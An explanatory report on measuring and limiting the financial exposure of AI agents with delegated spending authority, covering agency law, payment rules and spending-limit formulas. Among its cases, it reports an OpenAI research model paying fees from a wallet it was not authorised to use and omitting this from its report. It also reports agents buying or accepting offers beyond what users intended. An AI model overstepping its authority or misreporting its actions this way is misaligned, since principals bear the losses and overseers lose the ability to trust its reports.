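# Bounding the financial exposure created by AI agents with delegated authority

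## What an AI agent with spending authority can lose

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Agents now pay invoices, buy services and accept offers, and some designs have them trade in financial markets. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. The other side of each transaction, such as a supplier, dealer, customer or another party's agent, is a counterparty. A principal whose agent pays the wrong party, orders too much or accepts bad terms can lose money or end up owing it. Human employees make the same mistakes, but an agent can repeat one with dozens of counterparties before anyone looks at the account. Bounding the principal's financial exposure means finding out how large that loss can get and keeping it from getting any larger.

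Researchers define such agents slightly differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as one that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each transaction, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks or other agents. This definition excludes tools in which a person confirms every trade, chatbots that only advise, and trading bots that follow fixed rules. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, uses a different test, which is whether the software can create or discharge obligations. A simple script that can move assets may qualify, but a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot commit anyone to anything does not. Gong's test is better suited to studying losses because exposure comes from the power to make commitments, and the software's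 sophistication mostly affects how predictably it uses that power.

### From instruction to discovery

Delegated authority is the set of acts the principal permits the agent to perform on its behalf, with any limits on amount, time, purpose and counterparty. In a purchase, for example, the principal gives an instruction, and the agent chooses a product, a price and a supplier, then pays or agrees a contract. The transaction settles when the money and the goods change hands. If the agent made an error, the principal finds out later, perhaps only when the goods arrive.

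Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reported that Annica Benning, who had returned a swimsuit, asked her agent, made by the startup Instinct, to show her alternatives from the same site. The agent picked one and sent her a link to approve the purchase. Benning says she never approved it, yet she received a confirmation email and could not cancel the order. According to her, the approval link applied to credit cards, and the agent had paid with store credit. She believed she had authorized the agent only to suggest items, but the controls let it buy them. Only the price of a bikini was at stake, but the same gap could matter for much larger sums.

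The same thing can happen inside a firm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical purchase of server hardware. The buyer authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000, realises partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the intended figure, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Commitments between firms are hard to undo because the counterparty acts on them by shipping goods, setting stock aside or committing its own subcontractors.

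An agent can also bind its principal without paying anything. In September 2026 Meta's assistant Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling and gave the buyer his pickup address. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Robb had set a permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask him about offers.

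In all three cases the relevant limit was the one the software applied, whatever the principal had in mind. Exposure therefore has to include acts outside the agent's permission wherever the controls would let them through. (Whether such acts legally bind the principal is a separate matter.)

The time it takes to stop an agent matters as much as the amount it can spend. That time runs from the agent's first harmful act until it can no longer transact, and discovery can take up most of it. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI ran short of funds for a coding task and paid the fees from a wallet that nobody had authorised it to use. It left this out of its report on the finished job. OpenAI discovered the payment 91 days later, on 25 September, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*. The tokens belonged to a test network and had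 no monetary value, but an agent with live payment credentials could have kept transacting throughout that period.

### Authority exposure and counterparty exposure

Authority exposure is the most the principal can lose, or become bound to pay, through an agent's acts before someone stops the agent. Counterparty exposure is what the principal would lose if a counterparty failed to carry out its side of transactions already made.

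Suppose an agent orders $12,000 of unneeded packaging from a reliable supplier. The supplier delivers it, and the firm owes $12,000 for goods it cannot use. This loss falls under authority exposure. If the agent instead orders the right packaging at the right price and pays in advance, but the supplier goes bankrupt before shipping, the firm can lose up to $12,000 even though the agent did its job. That loss falls under counterparty exposure. A single payment can fall under both, such as an advance to a supplier that the agent should never have chosen. The firm can lose that money only once, so adding the two figures would overstate the total.

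Currency forwards show the difference between authority loss and counterparty loss more clearly. A forward is a contract to exchange one currency for another on a later date at a rate fixed today. If an agent enters a forward it should not have and the market moves against the firm, the firm suffers an authority loss, because it must honour the contract and a financially sound dealer will enforce it. If the market instead moves in the firm's favour, the contract gains value, and the firm suffers a counterparty loss if the dealer fails.

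The remedies differ too. Netting replaces obligations that run in opposite directions with a single balance. If a dealer owes the firm $80,000 on one contract and the firm owes the dealer $50,000 on another, netting leaves the firm with $30,000 at risk. Collateral is assets that one party pledges and the other may keep if a specified failure occurs. If the dealer pledged $20,000 of it, the firm would have only $10,000 at risk. Only a limit on the agent, however, can prevent it from ordering useless packaging.

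A limit on the size of each transaction does not cap the total an agent can commit. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that a customer-facing agent can take many actions, each below the ceiling, that together cause damage no single one could. The consultancy Thoughtworks makes a similar point about commitments that do not look like spending. Ten permitted purchases may leave a firm dependent on one supplier or tied into overlapping contracts. The problem is worse with several agents. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, describes fifty purchasing agents that watch the same supplier's price. When the price jumps, they all buy at once, each within its own cap of $50,000 an order, and together they commit a seven-figure sum that no reviewer approved. Firms therefore need a cumulative limit on the total that an agent, or a group of agents, may commit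 within a period.

### Ceilings, estimates and transfers

A firm that says it has "bounded" its exposure to an agent may mean it has set a hard limit on losses, estimated them or moved them to someone else. These give very different protection.

A hard ceiling is a loss limit that holds whatever the agent does, provided the mechanism enforcing it works. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays advice that consumers open a dedicated checking account with a limited balance for the agent. If the bank refuses overdrafts and the agent has no other means of payment, the agent cannot spend more than the balance. It may still be able to order goods on credit, so it could incur debts larger than the balance.

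Expected loss is the average loss per period, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Tail loss is the loss in rare, severe outcomes. It is usually measured by value at risk, which is a quantile of the loss distribution, and expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond that quantile. For example, an agent with a ceiling of $30,000 a day might be estimated to lose nothing on 97 days in 100, $1,000 on two of them and $20,000 on one. Its expected loss is $220 a day. Its value at risk at the 95% level is zero because it loses nothing on more than 95 days in 100. Its expected shortfall at the same level is $4,400, the average of the five worst days. These estimates do not rule out a loss of the full $30,000 on any given day.

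Some controls put a hard ceiling on estimated losses rather than actual ones. Mohammadi's proposed system charges every purchase against a shared budget before it goes through, and refuses any purchase that would overdraw the budget. The charge is an estimate, set at the 95th percentile, of the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery. In the simulation, charges came to 52 cents per dollar spent, while actual losses averaged 25 cents. The $250,000 budget is a hard ceiling on total charges, assuming, among other things, that the ledger is consistent and the agents' identities are authentic. It limits actual losses only as well as the charges predict them. Mohammadi therefore separates the two guarantees, and lists stale prices and unmodelled correlations among the ways real losses could exceed the budget.

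Transferring a loss changes who bears it but not its size. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Contract terms can also transfer losses to the principal. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's online terms treat every transaction that a customer's agent initiates as authorised by the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. A principal that transfers its losses to an insurer or a card company depends on that company to pay, so part of its authority exposure becomes counterparty exposure.

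### What agents may transact in late 2026

In 2026, card networks expanded what agents may buy. Reid and colleagues note that since January, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let holders of certain Australian bank cards authorise an agent to complete purchases. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Helps Danske Bank With Denmark-First Agentic Transaction* reports that in September Mastercard announced the first purchase and payment by an agent in Denmark, a coffee tasting for a Danske Bank customer.

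Businesses can delegate more than that. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June, lets a firm issue credentials to its own agents, define what they may buy and how much they may spend, and enforce those limits at the point of payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services on these terms. In a demonstration reported in Phonandroid's *Mastercard laisse désormais des IA payer à votre place*, a marketing agency approved one budget, and its agent then made nine payments to two suppliers without separate approval for each. Visa and two payments companies, BILL and Billtrust, give the agent less discretion. In their live pilot, described in The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*, agents pay supplier invoices that the buyer has already approved. The largest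 reported figure is from China, where Alipay's AI Pay handled 120 million transactions in a week, according to reports cited by Thoughtworks. Users made these purchases in conversation with an assistant, so they may have confirmed many of them.

In October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup all said that they do not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and move money, though read-only access through approved channels remains possible or is in development. Schwab's chief executive said the firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money, National Law Review reports. Part of the difficulty is that many banks, according to sources cited in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), cannot tell whether an agent's activity in an account follows the user's instructions. PYMNTS found that consumers were becoming less interested in delegating authority even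 as they used AI more.

Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that most agents were either internal, with output people could check, or outward-facing, with narrow tasks and strict guardrails. Firms rarely designed several agents to work together. A company that runs a group of purchasing agents is therefore ahead of common practice, although the pilots above already contain most of the parts of such a system.

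### A distributor with 21 agents

A hypothetical distributor runs 20 purchasing agents, all on the same AI model. The agents buy from 50 suppliers and pay from one shared account. A separate treasury agent trades currency forwards with three dealers.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agents | 20, on one AI model |
| Suppliers | 50 |
| Balance of the shared account | $2 million |
| Payment limit, per agent and transaction | $5,000 |
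| Payment limit, per agent and day | $25,000 |
| New orders each agent may leave unpaid | $15,000 |
| Treasury agent | 1, trading currency forwards |
| Dealers | 3 |

The purchasing agents share a model, and Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can appear identically across agents built to the same specification. Unpaid orders create debts without drawing on the account, so the agents can commit more than its $2 million balance.

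The treasury agent needs a different kind of limit, because the loss on a forward depends on how the market moves after the trade. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) expresses trading authority as six maximums: order size, the percentage held in one position, gross exposure, net exposure, daily loss, and the number of orders in a period.

A risk manager at the distributor would first establish whom the agents' acts legally bind, because an order that does not bind the company may cost it nothing. The manager would then measure the most each agent can commit before someone stops it, using a scale on which a purchase order and a forward contract can be compared. Netting removes the obligations that offset each other, and collateral, escrow or insurance secures part of what remains. The manager can then estimate how likely and how large the remaining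 losses are, and add up the exposures of all 21 agents, allowing for the chance that they fail at once. The manager would use that total to set limits on each agent and on the group, which the payment and ordering systems must enforce.

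## Establishing which acts of the agent bind the principal

A firm can tell its purchasing agent to spend no more than $5,000 and still owe a supplier $50,000 for an order the agent placed. The supplier's right to enforce the order depends partly on whether it could reasonably believe the agent had authority to place it, and a supplier who has never heard of the limit may have good reason to believe that.

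Contract and agency law determine whether the principal owes the supplier, while separate payment rules determine whether a bank or card issuer must refund money that has already left the account. A bank may therefore have no duty to refund a payment even when the supplier has no right to keep it, and a card refund does not by itself cancel a valid debt.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law in the United States comes mostly from state court decisions. The standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow although it does not bind them.

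An agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take that action. For example, a human buyer whose employer has set a $5,000 limit has actual authority to place a $4,000 order but not a $50,000 one.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances are not enough. If the buyer has apparent authority, the employer owes the money even though the buyer disobeyed.

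DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses two cases that show how much the question of whether a company is bound depends on the facts. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a record company hired singers for recitals that demonstrated its recordings. The company had told its agent to promise fees only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent promised them unconditionally, which was normal in the music business. The singers didn't know about the restriction, and the company had to honour the agent's terms. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man with a Recovery Express e-mail address bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because the court held that an e-mail address alone gave the seller no reasonable basis for thinking that the man could commit the company to such a purchase.

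Two other rules in the Restatement matter for anyone relying on an internal limit. A principal that conceals its identity from a supplier cannot use private instructions to reduce the authority that the supplier would otherwise have assumed the agent had. Withdrawing an agent's actual authority also does not end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. A firm that cancels an agent's payment credentials but leaves it able to e-mail suppliers may therefore keep incurring debts.

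A human agent who exceeds their authority also breaches a duty to the principal, who may be able to recover the loss from them. Software has no assets, so the principal of an AI agent bears the loss unless they have a claim against the company that provides the agent.

### Software that is not a legal person

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, each of whom consents to it. A computer program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so DeMott concludes that it can be neither principal nor agent. In her account it is an instrument of the person using it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and the user is responsible for its malfunctions, even unanticipated ones. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes on a "frolic" of their own, but a user cannot make that argument about a program.

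Legislation supports the same conclusion. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' model statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*. It defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of initiating an action or responding to electronic records without review by an individual. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of the programs' actions or saw the terms. The official comments describe the program as a tool, attribute its acts to the person using it, and find the necessary intention in how that person programs and uses it.

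The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and other law still determines the terms and effect of their contracts. Its drafters assumed that software would stay within its preset programming, but foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

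Whether courts treat an AI agent as a tool or by analogy with a human agent could matter when it places an unusual order. If the agent is a tool, the order is the principal's own act. The supplier does not have to show that the agent had authority, and the principal needs an ordinary contract defence, such as mistake, to avoid the order. If courts apply agency law by analogy, the supplier has to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority because of something the principal did. That would better protect the principal against an order no sensible supplier would have taken at face value.

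The argument for the tool approach is that the principal chose to deploy the software and can restrict it, whereas the supplier usually cannot see its instructions. But unlike a fax machine, a modern agent fills gaps in its instructions. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to analyse this discretion, the agent's loyalty and the information that the agent has but its principal lacks. He also warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail against systems that act very fast and whose decisions people cannot interpret. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has paid too little attention to the third parties agents deal with, although they are central to agency law. Desai (2026) compares the computer scientist's "agent" with the Restatement's definition of agency as a consensual relationship between persons.

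None of this gives a principal much reason to expect that it can disown its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. When measuring exposure, it is prudent to assume that an order sent through the agent's genuine credentials binds the principal unless there is a specific reason it does not.

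Mistake may release the principal, but the Uniform Act gives only narrow relief. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in transmitted records and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught. An individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from someone else's software can also avoid the order if the software offered no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly and keeps no benefit. This second rule does not help a firm whose own agent made the error, so unless an agreed procedure applies, the firm must rely on its contract and the general law of mistake. Bad judgement may not count as a mistake, for example if the agent ordered the quantity it had calculated.

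### Who bears an excessive payment

Three sets of US rules govern most of the payments an agent might make. All three tend to leave the customer with the loss when an agent holding valid credentials exceeds its instructions.

| Rule | Payments covered | Who usually bears the excess | What can shift the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumer accounts | The consumer | Telling the bank that the agent's authority has ended |
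| Regulation Z | Credit cards | The cardholder | Telling the issuer, or disputing the goods |
| Article 4A | Commercial payment orders | The business customer | A failure by the bank to follow the agreed security procedure or written restrictions |

**Regulation E.** Under the text in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if another person initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. That sounds favourable to a consumer whose agent overspent. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", until the consumer notifies the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Access devices include debit cards, PINs and other means of initiating a transfer, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* explains. (The CFPB is the US Consumer Financial Protection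 Bureau.)

Suppose a consumer gives an agent her debit card details and tells it to spend up to $200, and it spends $900. She bears the full $900, because the payment counts as authorised whether the agent is treated as her tool or the provider is treated as a person to whom she gave access. Regulation E's liability caps of $50 and $500, described in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, apply only to unauthorised transfers, so they do not help her.

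The regulation, however, forbids banks from using contracts to increase a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers. Wells Fargo's new terms, which treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised, probably change little for a customer who willingly handed over her credentials. But if a fraudster had taken control of the agent, the customer could argue that the terms impose more liability than the regulation allows.

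Under Regulation Z, credit card use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is at most $50. According to the official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is liable for the whole amount if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the cardholder has already told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. State law decides whether authority existed, and a federal appeals court opinion on FindLaw confirms that courts rely mainly on ordinary agency law. A transaction initiated through fraud counts as unauthorised, so the cardholder's liability could differ between a hijacked agent and one that merely overspent.

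Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. A 2026 law-firm alert on Mondaq predicts that consumers who dislike an agent's choice will frame their complaints this way, and that merchants will bear the resulting losses in practice. The $50 cap protects organisations too, but an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for an organisation's employees may agree on different terms with it, so businesses should check their card agreements.

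Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs wire transfers and other commercial payment orders. The Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* makes an order effective if the customer authorised it or is responsible for it under agency law. An order is also effective, "whether or not authorized", if the bank and customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* contains the same rule. An agent with valid credentials will normally pass the security procedure, so the firm bears the payment.

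The bank must also follow any written restriction the customer places on which orders it may accept, provided the bank had time to act on the restriction and it does not conflict with their agreement. A firm that instructs its bank in writing to reject payments above $5,000 from a particular agent is therefore in a much stronger position than one that sets the limit only in its own software.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. The provider must generally refund an unauthorised payment, and a record that someone used the customer's credentials does not necessarily prove consent. But a customer who was grossly negligent with those credentials can bear the whole loss, and business customers can contract out of some of the protection.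 Neither law mentions AI agents. A customer who gave an agent general permission to pay may have consented in advance to a series of payments, so an excessive one could still count as authorised.

### A $50,000 order from an agent limited to $5,000

Suppose one of the distributor's 20 purchasing agents orders $50,000 of packaging through a supplier's website, with payment due in 30 days. The distributor's payment system blocks any single payment over $5,000, but it does not check orders placed on suppliers' websites.

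If the supplier knew about the limit, the distributor probably owes nothing, because the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority for the order. If a court treated the agent as a tool, the distributor could argue instead that the supplier had reason to know the order was a mistake. In either case, the distributor should reject the goods promptly, because keeping and using them would give the supplier a claim to payment. If the distributor has already paid, its bank may not owe it a refund, in which case it must recover the money from the supplier. The authority loss is then also a counterparty exposure, because it depends on whether the supplier can repay.

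The supplier's knowledge would not help the distributor against ten separate orders of $5,000. Each is within the limit, so the supplier could probably enforce all of them.

If the supplier did not know about the limit, the distributor may well owe $50,000. The distributor gave the agent an account on the supplier's website and paid for its earlier orders, which could reasonably suggest that the agent had authority to buy packaging. The supplier's case is strongest if orders of $50,000 are common in the trade. It is weaker if the agent had never ordered more than $3,000, because the sudden increase should perhaps have prompted the supplier to call. The distributor cannot count on that argument, which would help it less if the court treated the order as the distributor's own act. The distributor's authority exposure is $50,000, even though it might resell the packaging for $30,000 and lose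 only $20,000.

The contract could also make the limit a condition, so that, for example, no order above $5,000 takes effect until a named employee confirms it. Without that confirmation the distributor does not owe the $50,000, even if nobody at the supplier remembered the clause. This is safer than a notice because the distributor does not have to prove what the supplier knew when the order arrived, which could be difficult if the supplier's software accepted it. But the distributor must apply the clause consistently. If it had paid for several unconfirmed orders of $8,000, the supplier could argue that the parties had dropped the condition in practice.

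### What the principal can do beforehand

The cheapest measure is to tell counterparties what the agent may do. The distributor can send each of its 50 suppliers the limits on order size and total spending, ask for an acknowledgement, and notify them again whenever it reduces or withdraws an agent's authority. Company treasuries already give dealers lists of who may trade and how much they may commit, so the treasury agent's limits can go on the same list. Banks and card issuers need separate notice because, under Regulations E and Z, a customer who has handed over credentials generally remains liable until the bank or issuer learns that the permission has ended.

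Notices are easy to lose, and a supplier's ordering software may never read them. It is better to put the limit in the transaction itself, in the text of the purchase order or in a signed mandate that the supplier's system can check. A supplier that receives a $50,000 order marked "valid up to $5,000" can hardly claim to have been misled. However, technical permission differs from legal authority. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that a system authorised an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

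The principal should also agree with the agent's provider on who bears which losses. According to the alert on Mondaq, the division of liability is largely settled between customers and banks but unsettled between users and providers. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never asked for a longer connection, yet could reasonably say that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Visa requires providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Compliance protects a provider from network penalties, but the user can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

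A workable contract could make the provider pay when the agent breaches a numerical limit, such as one on price or quantity, and leave the principal to bear losses from poor choices within those limits. The price of this protection will depend on bargaining power. According to the alert, large merchants can shift the risk of disputed authority to agent platforms, while smaller ones may lack the leverage. Small firms buying an agent service are likely to face the same problem. Even a provider that accepts the risk may cap its liability, which could leave most of a large loss with the principal.

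Whatever the contract terms, someone will have to prove what happened. A Mondaq article on loss allocation calls the hard cases "misauthorized", meaning that the principal delegated some authority, the agent and its credentials were genuine, and the supplier may have acted in good faith, but the principal never wanted the result. The user, merchant, platform and payment company may each hold only part of the record. Wagner and Mushahwar, writing on Mondaq, therefore advise firms to use their contracts to secure access to the provider's logs and records of intent, and to preserve them for disputes.

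### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

Card issuers could voluntarily cover some of these losses. Kiplinger treats American Express's protection as already available, but as of May 2026, American Express's *The next generation of commerce* said that the company would offer it "in the future" and publish the full terms later. The scheme may have started since then, so a customer should check the current terms before relying on it.

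The summary terms limit the promise considerably. They apply to credit cards American Express issues in the United States. The agent must be registered with the company and connected to its developer kit, a restriction that Fortune (2026) also reported. The agent must also send American Express a statement, authenticated by the customer, of what the customer wants to buy. Covered errors include purchases that depart from this statement. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible. American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

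The distributor's $50,000 order would fall outside these terms because the supplier sent an invoice instead of charging a card. If the agent had used an eligible card, and the authenticated statement had set a maximum of $5,000, the purchase would count as a covered error. The protection would then extend to the full charge and other reasonable charges that the error caused directly. But American Express can change the terms at any time, and each claim is subject to its review. A principal should therefore treat the promise as a possible source of recovery but still count the full $50,000 as authority exposure.

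## Measuring the most one agent can commit before it is stopped

To find the most an agent could cost, a risk manager has to look at what it is able to do, because an agent that has behaved well for months can still fail. The manager lists everything of value the agent can reach, then finds how fast it can transact and how long it would take to stop the agent. Those figures give the most it could pay out. Adding the unpaid orders and open positions it could leave behind gives the gross commitment, before any refund or resale. This total assumes that every order sent through the agent's genuine credentials binds the principal.

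### Listing what the agent can reach

The list starts with bank accounts, cards and wallets. It should also include supplier accounts that allow orders on credit, contracts the agent can sign or renew, credentials for services that charge by use, and any goods the agent can sell. For each item, the manager separates money the agent can already move from obligations it can create, because the agent can still take on debt when an account is empty.

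For the distributor, the list might look like this:

| What the agent can reach | Money it can move | Obligations it can create | Ceiling for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account (purchasing) | Up to $2 million | None | $5,000 a payment, $25,000 a day |
| Ordering accounts at 50 suppliers (purchasing) | None | Unpaid orders | $15,000, if every ordering route checks it |
| Software services on a flat subscription (purchasing) | None | None | Not needed |
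| Trading lines with three dealers (treasury) | None at the outset | Currency forwards | No fixed maximum loss |

The flat subscription matters because a credential for a service that bills by use works like a credit line, often with no stated limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that criminals using stolen access to AI services ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Although no agent caused those losses, one holding the same credentials could run up the same bill. Such credentials can also be several steps removed from the principal. Gong points out that an agent may rely on an outside model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, each with its own suppliers, so the manager needs to know which of them can bill the principal.

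Goods belong on the list because an agent can lose money by selling too cheaply. The AI company Anthropic let a modified version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) says that the shop lost money over time, and that employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also gave some items away and kept returning to discount codes after announcing that it would end them, according to Anthropic. A limit on outgoing payments would have prevented none of this. (Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in its second phase, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports.)

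An account may hold more than the principal put in, so its balance needs checking too. In February 2026 a developer gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000. According to pashpashpash's *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. A software error later forced the owner to start a new session, in which the agent had no record of this gift. When someone online asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token to send to him. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

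The owner valued the tokens at $450,000, while ForkLog put them at about $250,000. Selling them might have raised less than either figure, because such a large sale could have pushed the price down. Even so, the lower valuation is five times what he had deposited. The agent did all the damage in one transfer, so a cap on the size of each transfer would have limited the loss, but a faster reaction would not have.

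### How fast the agent can transact, and for how long

An agent can act far faster than it normally does. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) relays a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 calls to paid cloud services in less than an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges, with no attacker involved. The average call cost little more than $3, so a per-transaction limit would have made no difference. The manager should therefore base the estimate on the fastest rate that the payment or ordering system will accept rather than the agent's usual pace.

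The time to stop is the sum of several delays. A record of the harmful act has to appear, and a person or program has to notice it. Someone then has to decide to cut the agent off, and the cut-off has to take effect, including for payments already in the queue.

The first delay depends on which record the firm watches. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs an agent's call within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data a day later. Alerts on activity can therefore catch a runaway agent while it is still running, whereas alerts on spending may come only after the bill has built up. The accounting agent would have cost about $1.2 million if it had kept up its pace for 24 hours. Automatic controls can lag too. One practitioner cited by InfoQ warned that Amazon's budget actions run on the same schedule as its budget data updates, so a burst of charges can continue for hours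 before a block takes effect.

People also add delays, particularly outside working hours. Suppose an agent makes its first bad payment at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and nobody looks at the account until 8 a.m. on Monday. Stopping the agent then takes at least 54 hours, even if the employee who notices can disable it in a minute. A manager who wants a ceiling should use the slowest case that could realistically occur. The average response time is more useful for estimating expected loss.

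### The payment formula

The most an agent can pay out before someone stops it is the smallest of three amounts:

**Maximum payments = min(F, L, s × r × T)**

F is the money the agent can reach, and L is the cumulative limit on its payments during the time to stop. The last term is the product of the largest permitted transaction (s), the maximum number of transactions per minute (r), and the time to stop in minutes (T).

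A limit belongs in the formula only if some system outside the agent checks it before the money moves. This excludes instructions in the agent's prompt and thresholds that only send an alert. The last term is a hard ceiling if the payment system caps the rate and automatically cuts the agent off after a set time T, but it is only an estimate if T is a guess about how quickly staff will react.

An agent may have several payment methods. If it has a card with a $10,000 limit and can also draw $25,000 from a bank account, it can spend $35,000 in total, because reaching the limit on one does not stop it from using the other. The manager applies the formula to each method and adds the results, unless a single limit covers them all.

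Suppose the distributor's only control were its $5,000 limit per payment, an agent could make two payments a minute, and staff needed an hour to stop it. One agent could send $5,000 × 2 × 60, or $600,000. If all 20 agents failed together, they could in principle send $12 million in that hour, but they would empty the $2 million account in ten minutes, so the balance would be the effective limit.

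The daily limit of $25,000 changes the result considerably. An agent reaches it after five payments, which takes about two and a half minutes, and cannot pay anything more that day. Whether staff take ten minutes or six hours to respond no longer affects the total, provided they stop the agent before the limit resets. If they do not, the manager has to count the limit once for every day on which the agent could pay. The weekend failure touches three calendar days:

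| Payment limits in force | Stopped within an hour, same day | Stopped after the 54-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a payment only | $600,000 | $2 million (the whole account) |
| $5,000 a payment and $25,000 a day | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The agent could pay $50,000 in even one hour if that hour spans midnight, when its $25,000 daily limit resets. A limit on any rolling 24-hour period prevents this. Over longer periods, a daily limit gives much less protection. OpenAI took 91 days to discover its research model's unauthorised payment. In that time, a limit of $25,000 a day would allow more than $2.2 million in payments, enough to empty the distributor's account.

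### Adding unpaid orders and open positions

Each purchasing agent can pay out $25,000 a day and leave another $15,000 of new orders unpaid, so an agent stopped on the same day can commit at most $40,000. It cannot exceed this total by paying for some orders to make room for others, because those payments count toward its daily limit.

The $40,000 maximum holds only if the order limit covers every way the agent can order. In the earlier $50,000 packaging example, the agent ordered through a supplier's website that the distributor's payment system did not check. While that route stays open, the $15,000 limit is only an instruction, and the real limit is the credit the supplier will give. The distributor could require all orders to go through its own purchasing system, or have each supplier enforce a cap. Each supplier's cap would need to be small, because 50 suppliers that each allow $15,000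 would together allow $750,000.

The treasury agent needs separate treatment because signing a forward usually moves no money at first. Suppose it agrees to sell €2 million in three months at $1.10 per euro, although the firm has no euros to sell. The firm loses $200,000 if the euro rises to $1.20 and $400,000 if it rises to $1.30, and the possible loss has no upper limit. If the agent had agreed to buy the €2 million at the same rate, the firm could lose at most $2.2 million, and only if the euro became worthless. If the agent had instead bought an option, which gives the firm the right but not the obligation to trade, the firm could lose no more than the price of the option.

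The treasury agent's forwards can also keep losing money after the agent is stopped, because each one stays open until someone closes it or it falls due. The manager therefore has to measure exposure until the firm no longer holds the position. They can record the size and direction of each contract the agent could enter, but cannot add a forward with no maximum loss to the $40,000 as if it were another unpaid order.

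### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A 2012 failure at the American broker Knight Capital showed how much an automated system could commit in a short time. The firm's order router followed fixed rules and used no AI. Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission without admitting or denying its findings about the failure.

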